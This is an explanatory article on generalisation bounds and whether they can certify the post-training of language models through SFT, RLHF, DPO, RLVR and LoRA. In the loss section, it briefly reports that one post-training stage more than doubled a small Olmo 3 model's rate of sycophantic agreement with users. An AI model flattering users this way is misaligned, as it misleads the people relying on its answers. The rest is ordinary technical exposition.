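# Generalisation bounds and the post-training of large language models

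## What a generalisation bound says and how language models are post-trained

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how a trained model performs beyond the sample it was measured on. It takes the failure rate on the sample (say, 2% of the test prompts), adds a margin for unlucky sampling, and gives an upper limit on the failure rate over all the prompts the sample represents. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built much of the classical theory around 1970, and its standard example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a few categories.

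To build a large language model, developers first train a network on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They then adjust the network with demonstrations, human preferences or automatic checks. In this second phase, called post-training, they try to make the model follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse dangerous requests. A claim that they succeeded is partly a claim about prompts nobody has tried yet. A generalisation bound could support such a claim if post-training meets the conditions under which the bound holds.

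### Loss, risk and the gap between them

A bound applies to a particular loss, which scores each output 0 if it is good and higher the worse it is. Theorists usually score an error as 1 and anything else as 0, but the right loss depends on the use. In *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000. A bound for one loss gives no information about another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a small version of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, agreed with users sycophantically. One stage of post-training more than doubled the rate, and a tight bound on that stage's training loss would still have held.

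Write $h$ for the model, $\ell$ for the loss, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution from which cases come, and $n$ for the number of cases in the sample. Two averages then matter:

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big],\qquad \hat{R}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

The population risk $R(h)$, which nobody observes, is the average loss over the whole distribution. The empirical risk $\hat{R}(h)$ is the average loss on the sample. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap, $R(h)-\hat{R}(h)$.

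Nearly all of the theory assumes that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is drawn from the same distribution and is unaffected by the others. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models*, acknowledge that real data often break this assumption. In a recommendation system, for instance, users' clicks depend on the time and on what other people are doing. The survey still uses the assumption, as most of the field does, because the proofs depend on it.

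### One model, fixed in advance

Take a single model, settled before anyone draws the sample, and a loss that lies between 0 and 1. Its $n$ losses are then independent draws with mean $R(h)$, like flips of a biased coin, and the question is how far their average can stray from the bias. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the answer in a few lines. For any $t>0$, the gap exceeds $s$ exactly when $e^{tn(R-\hat{R})}$ exceeds $e^{tns}$. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$. A lemma of Wassily Hoeffding caps the mean of that exponential at $e^{nt^2/8}$. Dividing gives $e^{nt^2/8-tns}$, and the choice $t=4s$ makes this as small as possible:

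$$\Pr\big(R(h)-\hat{R}(h)>s\big)\le e^{-2ns^2}.$$

Now call the right-hand side $\delta$, the probability of a misleading sample that one is prepared to accept, and solve for $s$. This is the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h)\le\hat{R}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the square root is $\sqrt{2.996/2000}\approx 0.039$. So if a model fails on 2% of 1,000 test prompts, its true failure rate is at most 5.9%, with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% widens the margin only to 0.059, but narrowing the margin to 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 cases.

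The 95% refers to the random sampling, not to the model. Seldin points out that the measured loss is the random quantity in the inequality. The true error is fixed but unknown, and the measured loss falls below it by more than the margin in at most one sample out of twenty.

The formula does not depend on the size of the model. A network with a trillion weights gets the same 0.039 as a rule with a single threshold, as long as the 1,000 cases played no part in producing or choosing either one.

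### Choosing a model with the same sample

Training causes problems with that last condition. Seldin compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate has taken one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and be chosen.

Suppose 1,000 models answer yes-or-no questions by independent coin flips, so each has a true error of 50%. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the luckiest model will show an error of about 45%. Adding 0.039 gives an upper bound just under 49%, which is below that model's true error. Hoeffding's inequality makes the bound likely to hold for each model individually. But with 1,000 models, the bound is almost certain to fail for at least one, and choosing the model with the lowest sample error selects one for which it fails.

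Training does this on a huge set of possible models, searching for one that does well on the sample. The nearest-neighbour rule is an extreme case. It gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its training error is always zero, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour, whatever its error elsewhere. Calling some of the data a test set does not by itself prevent bias. Seldin describes a person who tests one method, dislikes the result, tries a neural network, and keeps the network because it did better on the same test set. The network's test score is then biased too, because the person used it to choose the network.

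The simplest repair is to demand a guarantee that covers every candidate at once, a property called uniform convergence. Suppose there are $M$ candidates, all listed before anyone draws the sample. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities; this is the union bound. So allow each model a probability $\delta/M$ of a misleading sample instead of $\delta$. The $M$ allowances add up to $\delta$, and Hoeffding's inequality with the smaller allowance gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in the class,

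$$R(h)\le\hat{R}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because the statement holds for all the candidates together, it holds for whichever one is picked, by any method. For the thousand coin-flippers, the margin grows from 0.039 to 0.070 and the ceiling for the lucky one rises to about 52%, which is correct. Alquier describes the logarithm of $M$ as the term added for having to learn which predictor is best. This term grows slowly, so even a million candidates bring the margin to only 0.092. The margin is somewhat larger than necessary, because near-identical models tend to be lucky on the same samples but the formula counts them separately. The bound is equally valid if a prior gives some models a larger share of the budget $\delta$, provided the prior is fixed beforehand.

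A large enough class makes the bound useless, even though class size enters only through a logarithm. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, the class contains all $2^{2n}$ possible rules, and the sample covers $n$ students. Some rule fits the sample perfectly but does no better than chance on the other students, so its expected error is at least 25%. With $M=2^{2n}$, the margin in the formula is at least $\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx 0.83$. The resulting bound on the error is no lower than 83%, which is correct but useless because random guessing has an expected error of 50%.

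A generalisation bound is vacuous if it is no better than what is known without it. A vacuous bound is not evidence that a model generalises badly. A certificate, by contrast, is a useful bound computed as a number for one particular trained model. Alquier gives the example of a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

### How post-training works

A pretrained model continues text. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each token of a response $y$ a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole response, usually written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. This makes the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe all of post-training in these terms and sort its methods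 by where the training text comes from. Off-policy methods use text from elsewhere, such as human answers or another model's output, while on-policy methods use responses that the current model has just generated.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first, and it is off-policy. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. After several rounds of training, they chose the final SFT model by its score on a validation set, which is another case of selection from a finite list, like those above. SFT datasets have since grown. *Alignment Pretraining*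 (2026), which repeats most of the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples.

**Preference pairs.** Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. So a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

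$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses to a prompt have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. If one has a reward higher by 1, it is preferred about 73% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

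A reward model $r_\phi$ is a network trained to recover those hidden rewards. Its training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs for each. When the pairs were all shuffled into one dataset, a single pass was enough to overfit the reward model, because pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated. Ouyang and colleagues then kept each prompt's pairs together in training. The pairs are therefore not i.i.d., and counting 36 pairs from one prompt as 36 independent cases would shrink a Hoeffding margin sixfold without justification.

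**RLHF.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the policy to score well on the reward model. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

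with the second term averaged over prompts as well, and $\mathcal{D}$ now a distribution over prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution over responses lies from the reference policy's: it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the new policy generates. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice the training is a loop in which the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the weights towards what scored well. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels,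 and InstructGPT used 31,000 of them.

**DPO.** Direct preference optimisation gets rid of both the separate reward model and the loop. It rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

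$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training lowers this loss by making preferred responses more probable, relative to the reference policy, than rejected ones. The model generates no new responses during training, which saves work that PPO requires (*Large Language Models*, 2026). The preferences need not come from humans. Most of Olmo 3's preference pairs come in equal parts from a heuristic and from the judgments of another model, GPT-4.1.

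**RLVR.** For some tasks a program can check the answer: the number at the end of a mathematics problem, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the check as the reward. The core objective, as Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write it, is simply

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

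where $r$ is now a fixed rule instead of a learned network. Many versions add a KL penalty. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced RLVR under that name as a last stage after SFT and preference tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same order, and according to *WildTrace* (2026) current recipes typically combine SFT, DPO and some form of reinforcement learning.

**LoRA.** Any of these stages can update all the weights or only a few added ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does the latter. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d\times k$, and adds a product of two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d\times r$ and $A$ of size $r\times k$, so that the layer computes

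$$W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

with $\alpha$ a fixed scaling constant. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together form an adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r=16$, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million.

### Where post-training departs from the textbook

*The starting model is already capable.* The union bound above treats all $M$ candidates alike, as if training started with no knowledge and could end at any of them. Post-training starts from a model that can already write and reason, and the KL penalty or a small adapter often keeps it close to that starting point. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, after training on a few tens of thousands of prompts. The smaller model must have learned English in pretraining, because so few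 prompts could not have taught it. A sensible bound would therefore have a complexity term that measures only what post-training changed. This is valid as long as the starting model was fixed without using the sample, a condition that fails if the same prompts and answers were already in the pretraining text.

In the textbook setting, the distribution of cases stays fixed when the model changes. In the RLHF and RLVR objectives, the responses come from $\pi_\theta$ itself, so every change to the weights changes the distribution being averaged over. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to a finished policy if we draw 1,000 fresh prompts, sample one response to each, and score the responses between 0 and 1. The responses used to update the weights during training, however, came from earlier versions of the policy. Sampling also adds randomness, only part of which can be averaged away. Tang,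 Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, distinguish the error due to having finitely many prompts from the error due to sampling finitely many responses to each, and show that sampling more responses per prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts. DPO avoids sampling during training, but its loss is computed on pairs of existing responses, while users will read new responses from the model.

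*The score is learned.* Hoeffding's inequality takes the loss as given. In RLHF, the loss comes from a reward model fitted to a finite sample of noisy human judgements. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so even if the bound on its score is tight, its error needs a separate bound. RLVR removes the learned score, but only for the properties its checker tests.

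*Deployment prompts may differ from training prompts.* Tang and colleagues use one distribution for the prompts on which labellers compare responses and another for the prompts on which the policy is judged. InstructGPT is an ordinary example of the difference. Its customer prompts came mainly from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, with at most 200 from any one user, and more than 96% of the dataset was in English. Ouyang and colleagues chose not to use data from customers running the model in production. A bound computed from a sample of the training prompts would apply to new prompts of the same kind but not to production traffic, however large the sample.

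## Why bounds that cover every possible model say nothing here

The union bound needs a finite list of candidates. A computer supplies one, because it stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. Take a model with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each, tuned on 100,000 preference pairs from separate prompts. Let the loss be 1 whenever the tuned model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. The weights fill 64 billion bits, so there are $2^{64{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible models, and the margin (leaving out the confidence term, which is negligible here) is

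$$\sqrt{\frac{64\times10^{9}\times\ln 2}{2\times100{,}000}}\approx 471.$$

The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. Bringing the margin down to 0.1 would take about 2.2 trillion preference pairs.

The count overstates how varied the models are, though, because vast numbers of weight settings give the same answers. The classical theory has two finer measures of a class, both based on what the models do rather than how many there are.

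### VC dimension

If each rule answers "yes" to every number above its own threshold, there are infinitely many possible rules, so the union bound is infinite. But on a sample of $n$ different numbers these rules produce only $n+1$ patterns of answers, because moving the threshold within the gap between two neighbouring numbers doesn't change any answer. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of rules in the bound with the number of patterns.

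A class of rules shatters a set of points if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling those points yes or no. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. For thresholds it is 1, since no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of sorting mangoes into good and bad by colour and softness, with a straight line dividing the two groups. Lines can shatter three points that form a triangle but can never shatter four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

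In one standard form of the bound, a class of VC dimension $d$ and a sample of $n\ge d$ cases give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in the class,

$$R(h)\le\hat{R}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the mango lines, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.24 with 1,000 mangoes and 0.03 with 100,000. The margin depends on the ratio of $d$ to $n$. If the class can shatter the sample, all $2^n$ patterns are possible, and the middle term becomes $\sqrt{2\ln 2}\approx 1.18$ no matter how large $n$ is.

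Neural networks reach that point with relatively few weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a simple two-layer network with $2n+k$ weights can produce any labelling of $n$ inputs, where $k$ is the number of values describing each input. For 100,000 inputs of 1,000 values each, 201,000 weights are enough. The 4-billion-parameter model has 40,000 weights per preference pair. Language models usually use a transformer architecture rather than a two-layer network, and a transformer would need its own calculation. But the formula above would apply only if the model's VC dimension were at least 40,000 times smaller than its number of weights.

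### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension depends on the worst set of points anyone could choose. Rademacher complexity uses the inputs actually in the sample. Throw away the labels, replace them with coin flips $\sigma_i$ that are $+1$ or $-1$, and see how closely the best model in the class can match the flips:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H})=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\sigma_1h(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_nh(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

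A class with a single model scores 0, because a fixed set of answers matches random flips no better than chance. A class with just two rules, "always yes" and "always no", does slightly better by siding with whichever face came up more often, and on 1,000 cases its complexity is about 0.025. A class that can reproduce every sequence of flips scores 1. For the error rate of a yes-or-no classifier the bound is

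$$R(h)\le\hat{R}(h)+\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

so a complexity of 1 makes it vacuous. With preference data, the question becomes whether some setting of the weights could reproduce 100,000 coin flips in place of the labellers' choices. The choices that the labellers really made have no effect on the answer. Zhu and colleagues reach the same verdict on both measures for modern language models: they grow with the number of parameters and the resulting bounds are trivial.

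### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues ran the coin-flip test on real networks. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. Then they trained standard image classifiers on it with the same settings they had used for the true labels. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, fitted the random labels with 100% accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training set, and 85.75% on the test set.

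Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

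On the random labels, the generalisation gap was 90 percentage points, so any bound that held there needed a margin of at least 90 points. The VC dimension depends only on the architecture, and Rademacher complexity only on the architecture and the images, so neither changed when the labels did. A bound based on either measure must therefore have a margin of at least 90 points for the true labels as well, where the actual gap was 14 points. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to uniform stability, a measure of how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss, because its standard form also ignores the labels.

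The usual ways of restricting a network do not obviously help. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and Inception fitted random labels even with weight decay. One network, Alexnet, failed to fit them with weight decay. The experiment does not rule out measures that depend on the labels or on the particular weights that training finds.

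### Counting only the models that training reaches

Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to lower the loss, never reaches most of the settings a network allows. Many researchers therefore shrank the class by replacing the number of weights with norms, which measure how large the weights are or how far they have moved from their starting values. A typical norm-based bound takes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, multiplies these factors together and by the distance moved, then divides by $\sqrt{n}$ and by the confidence with which the network classifies its training examples. This looks promising for post-training, where the weights start at a good model and may not move far.

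Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one example per update, and stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' stretching factors grew in proportion to $n$. Together these grew faster than the $\sqrt{n}$ that the bounds divide by, so the bounds rose as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times the data, test error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds grew by a factor of 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger batches of examples per update, so the exact rates are specific to this set-up. Even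 so, cruder bounds based on counting parameters do shrink with more data.

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a cleverer choice of class could fix the problem. They built a case in which it can't. Each input has two parts. The first part carries the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$: it equals $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The second part, $z$, is pure noise spread over far more than $n$ dimensions, with a squared length close to 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on the training set. Its weights are then

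$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_iz_i.$$

- On a new input, the first part contributes $2nu\cdot 2yu=4y$. The noise contributes almost nothing, because unrelated random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The classifier is almost always right.
- On a training input, $w_2$ contains that input's own noise, which adds about $32y$. The total is about $36y$, so the classifier is right again, and more emphatically.
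- Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels. The total becomes $4y-32y=-28y$, and the classifier gets every case wrong.

The noise is symmetric, so this reversed dataset is as probable as the original. Uniform convergence lets us set aside a fraction $\delta$ of unlucky samples, but they must be the same samples for all models. Every sample is unlucky for the model trained on its mirror image. Breaking up every mirrored pair would mean setting aside half of all samples, and the theorem limits $\delta$ to at most a quarter. At least one pair therefore remains, and the model trained on one of its samples has a true error below a tiny $\epsilon$ but an error of 100% on the other sample. The uniform bound is therefore at least $1-\epsilon$, even though the class contains only models that training produces, all with a true error below $\epsilon$.

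Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer neural network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The network generalised well, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, it misclassified all of them, even with training sets as large as 60,000 points.

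The argument relies on samples on which a good model looks bad. An error in that direction would not harm a safety guarantee, so a purely one-sided bound could in principle avoid the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter concede this, but they point out that existing techniques control both directions at once, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem in their examples. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their result is consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem concerns whether a class is learnable under every distribution, and that a particular algorithm can do well on a particular distribution without uniform convergence.

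### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Someone may still find the right formula. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) looked for one in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, computing more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 trained image networks. Some measures looked promising and others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) followed up with 24 measures and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

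*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason. It calls a bound uniformly tight if the bound is close to the population risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. The student-ID example from the previous section, with every possible rule for $2n$ students and a sample of $n$, shows why this is impossible when the sample is small relative to the class. A rule that fits the sample perfectly could have come about in two ways. In the first, the algorithm always outputs this rule and the rule happens to be true, so its error is 0. In the second, the algorithm picked it from the many rules that fit, and the other students' birthdays are unrelated to it, so its error is about 25%. The rule and the sample are the same in both cases, so any formula computed from them gives the same number, which is off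 by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of the cases.

The general theorem applies to any class of VC dimension $d$ and any sample of at most $d/2$ cases. It shows that no estimate based on the trained model, the sample and the class can reliably come within about 1/8 of the true error. This failure occurs for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution considered.

Knowing the training algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues studied learners that favour some functions over others, in a problem with 11 possible labels where any two functions agree on 1/11 of the inputs. The learner's function is therefore either perfect or wrong about 91% of the time. The learner finds the true function if it is among the favoured ones. Otherwise, a favoured function may still fit the sample, and the learner outputs that one. No estimator came within 0.45 of the true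 error with a probability above 0.6, when guessing at random between the two possible values would achieve 0.5. So an algorithm can perform well even though no one can verify this from the training data alone. The theorem does not cover validation sets, because they bring in fresh cases. Gastpar and colleagues regard validation as a measurement after the fact that does little to explain why the model generalises.

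They see two ways out: name the distributions on which the bound should be tight, or make assumptions about the algorithm that exclude the troublesome kind of learning. The same group pursued the second in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), where they proved a new impossibility result for samples of at most $\sqrt{d}/10$ cases. If $d$ were 4 billion, that limit would be about 6,300 cases, so the result would not cover the 100,000 preference pairs. The group lists this kind of result for larger samples as an open question. They also proved that algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable when some training examples are removed do have tight bounds.

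Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, add a simple case in which accurate estimation is impossible. Among $2^n+1$ yes-or-no features, one is always "yes" and the rest are fair coins. After $n$ observations there is a constant chance that exactly one of the coins has also come up "yes" every time. The sample doesn't distinguish the two features, so someone who picks one of them cannot tell whether its true rate is 100% or 50%. Estimation can still work when the predictor has a suitable structure. Feldman and colleagues consider a simple classifier combined with a memorised list of its training mistakes. Its training error is always zero, so that error is useless as an estimate. A better estimate is the share of the sample made up of points that the simple classifier gets wrong and that occur exactly once. This is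 accurate whenever the simple classifier comes from a class whose VC dimension is small relative to the sample size, even though the full predictor memorises.

### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail for large networks, but argues that generalisation theory doesn't have to start again. The behaviour in Zhang's experiment isn't special to neural networks. Wilson fits a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise exactly. The class of possible polynomials is enormous, but the penalty steers the fit towards those with small high-order terms.

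Older tools can express this preference through a prior. If each model $h$ has a prior weight $P(h)$, the union bound holds with $\ln(1/P(h))$ in place of $\ln M$. Equal weights for all $2^{64{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ models give the same margin of 471 as before, but a model with a prior weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$ has a margin of only 0.19 on the same 100,000 pairs. The class's ability to fit random labels no longer matters, because a model that fits them will generally have a tiny prior weight and so a large margin. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

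Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that explanations of this kind show why networks generalise. The classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, while the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of one model, and in their view no theorem supports that step. Wilson's inequality is a theorem, but it holds for any prior, including one that favours complicated models. It does not explain why training on real data should end at a model to which the chosen prior gives a large weight. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks are more compressible after training, and calls the reason an open question. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, make the related point that most PAC-Bayes bounds can give a good guarantee only if the prior already puts enough weight on models that perform well.

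This dispute matters less for a certificate, because a valid bound with a small value is a guarantee whether or not it explains anything. The pretrained model is also an obvious source for a good prior in post-training, because it already performs well before any preference data are used.

### Loose bounds and broken assumptions

Wilson's reply deals with bounds that are valid but loose, which a larger sample or a better complexity term would tighten. But if a bound's assumptions are false, the true risk may lie above it, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

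Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, faced both problems in pretraining. The number of parameters made the usual bounds loose. The standard inequalities also did not apply, because the tokens of a text depend on one another and the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to each token, has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent cases and mixed a little uniform probability into each prediction to cap the loss. Both problems also arise in post-training.

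| Feature of post-training | Complaint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of weights | Loose | The class can fit far more cases than the sample contains |
| Capable starting model, small update | Loose | The margin is as large for a slight change as for a complete rewrite |
| DPO's logarithmic loss | Assumption fails | The loss has no upper limit |
| Several pairs from one prompt | Assumption fails | The pairs are not independent |
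| Responses sampled from the changing policy | Assumption fails | Each update changes the distribution of responses |
| Learned reward | Assumption fails, if the claim is about human judgement | The bound limits a different loss |
| New kinds of prompt in deployment | Assumption fails | The sample comes from another distribution |

Some of these failures are easy to fix. Counting wrongly ranked pairs instead of using DPO's own loss gives a loss between 0 and 1, as in the calculation that produced 471. Treating each prompt as one case, with the average loss over its pairs, restores independence. It also makes $n$ smaller, so the repaired bound is valid but looser.

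The earlier compression bounds for language models assume that a given model has a single loss on a given input. In RLVR, the reward also depends on which response the model samples, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that those bounds do not apply as they stand.

Whether overlap between the preference data and the pretraining text invalidates a bound depends on the bound. A bound that covers every possible setting of the weights remains valid, because the set of candidates was fixed before anyone collected the data, but its value of 471 is too large to be useful. A bound that gives extra prior weight to models near the pretrained one can be far smaller, but the overlap makes it invalid.

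## Finite sets of candidates and other priors over parameters

Wilson's reply relied on a union bound with prior weights. Its proof needs only one change to the earlier argument. Before anyone draws the sample, give each candidate $h$ a weight $P(h)$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then allow $h$ a probability $\delta P(h)$ of a misleading sample, where the earlier version allowed every model $\delta/M$. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each model with its own allowance, and the allowances add up to at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every candidate at once,

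$$R(h)\le\hat{R}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and expects the last one to be the best. The developer gives it half the weight and splits the other half equally among the remaining 19. With 1,000 test prompts and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043 for the last checkpoint and 0.058 for each of the others. Equal weights would have given 0.055 for all 20. The bound is still valid if the developer's guess is wrong, but it is slightly larger than it would have been with equal weights.

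### From single models to distributions over models

Weights that vary continuously cause a problem, because a smooth prior gives any exact setting a probability of zero, and $\ln(1/0)$ is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory avoids this by bounding the average risk over a distribution of models. The user picks a posterior $Q$ after seeing the data, and the bound applies to the average risk $R(Q)$ of models drawn from $Q$. David McAllester proved an early version in 1999. As Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, restate it, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $Q$ at once, a loss between 0 and 1 satisfies

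$$R(Q)\le\hat{R}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)+\tfrac{5}{2}\ln n+8}{2n-1}}.$$

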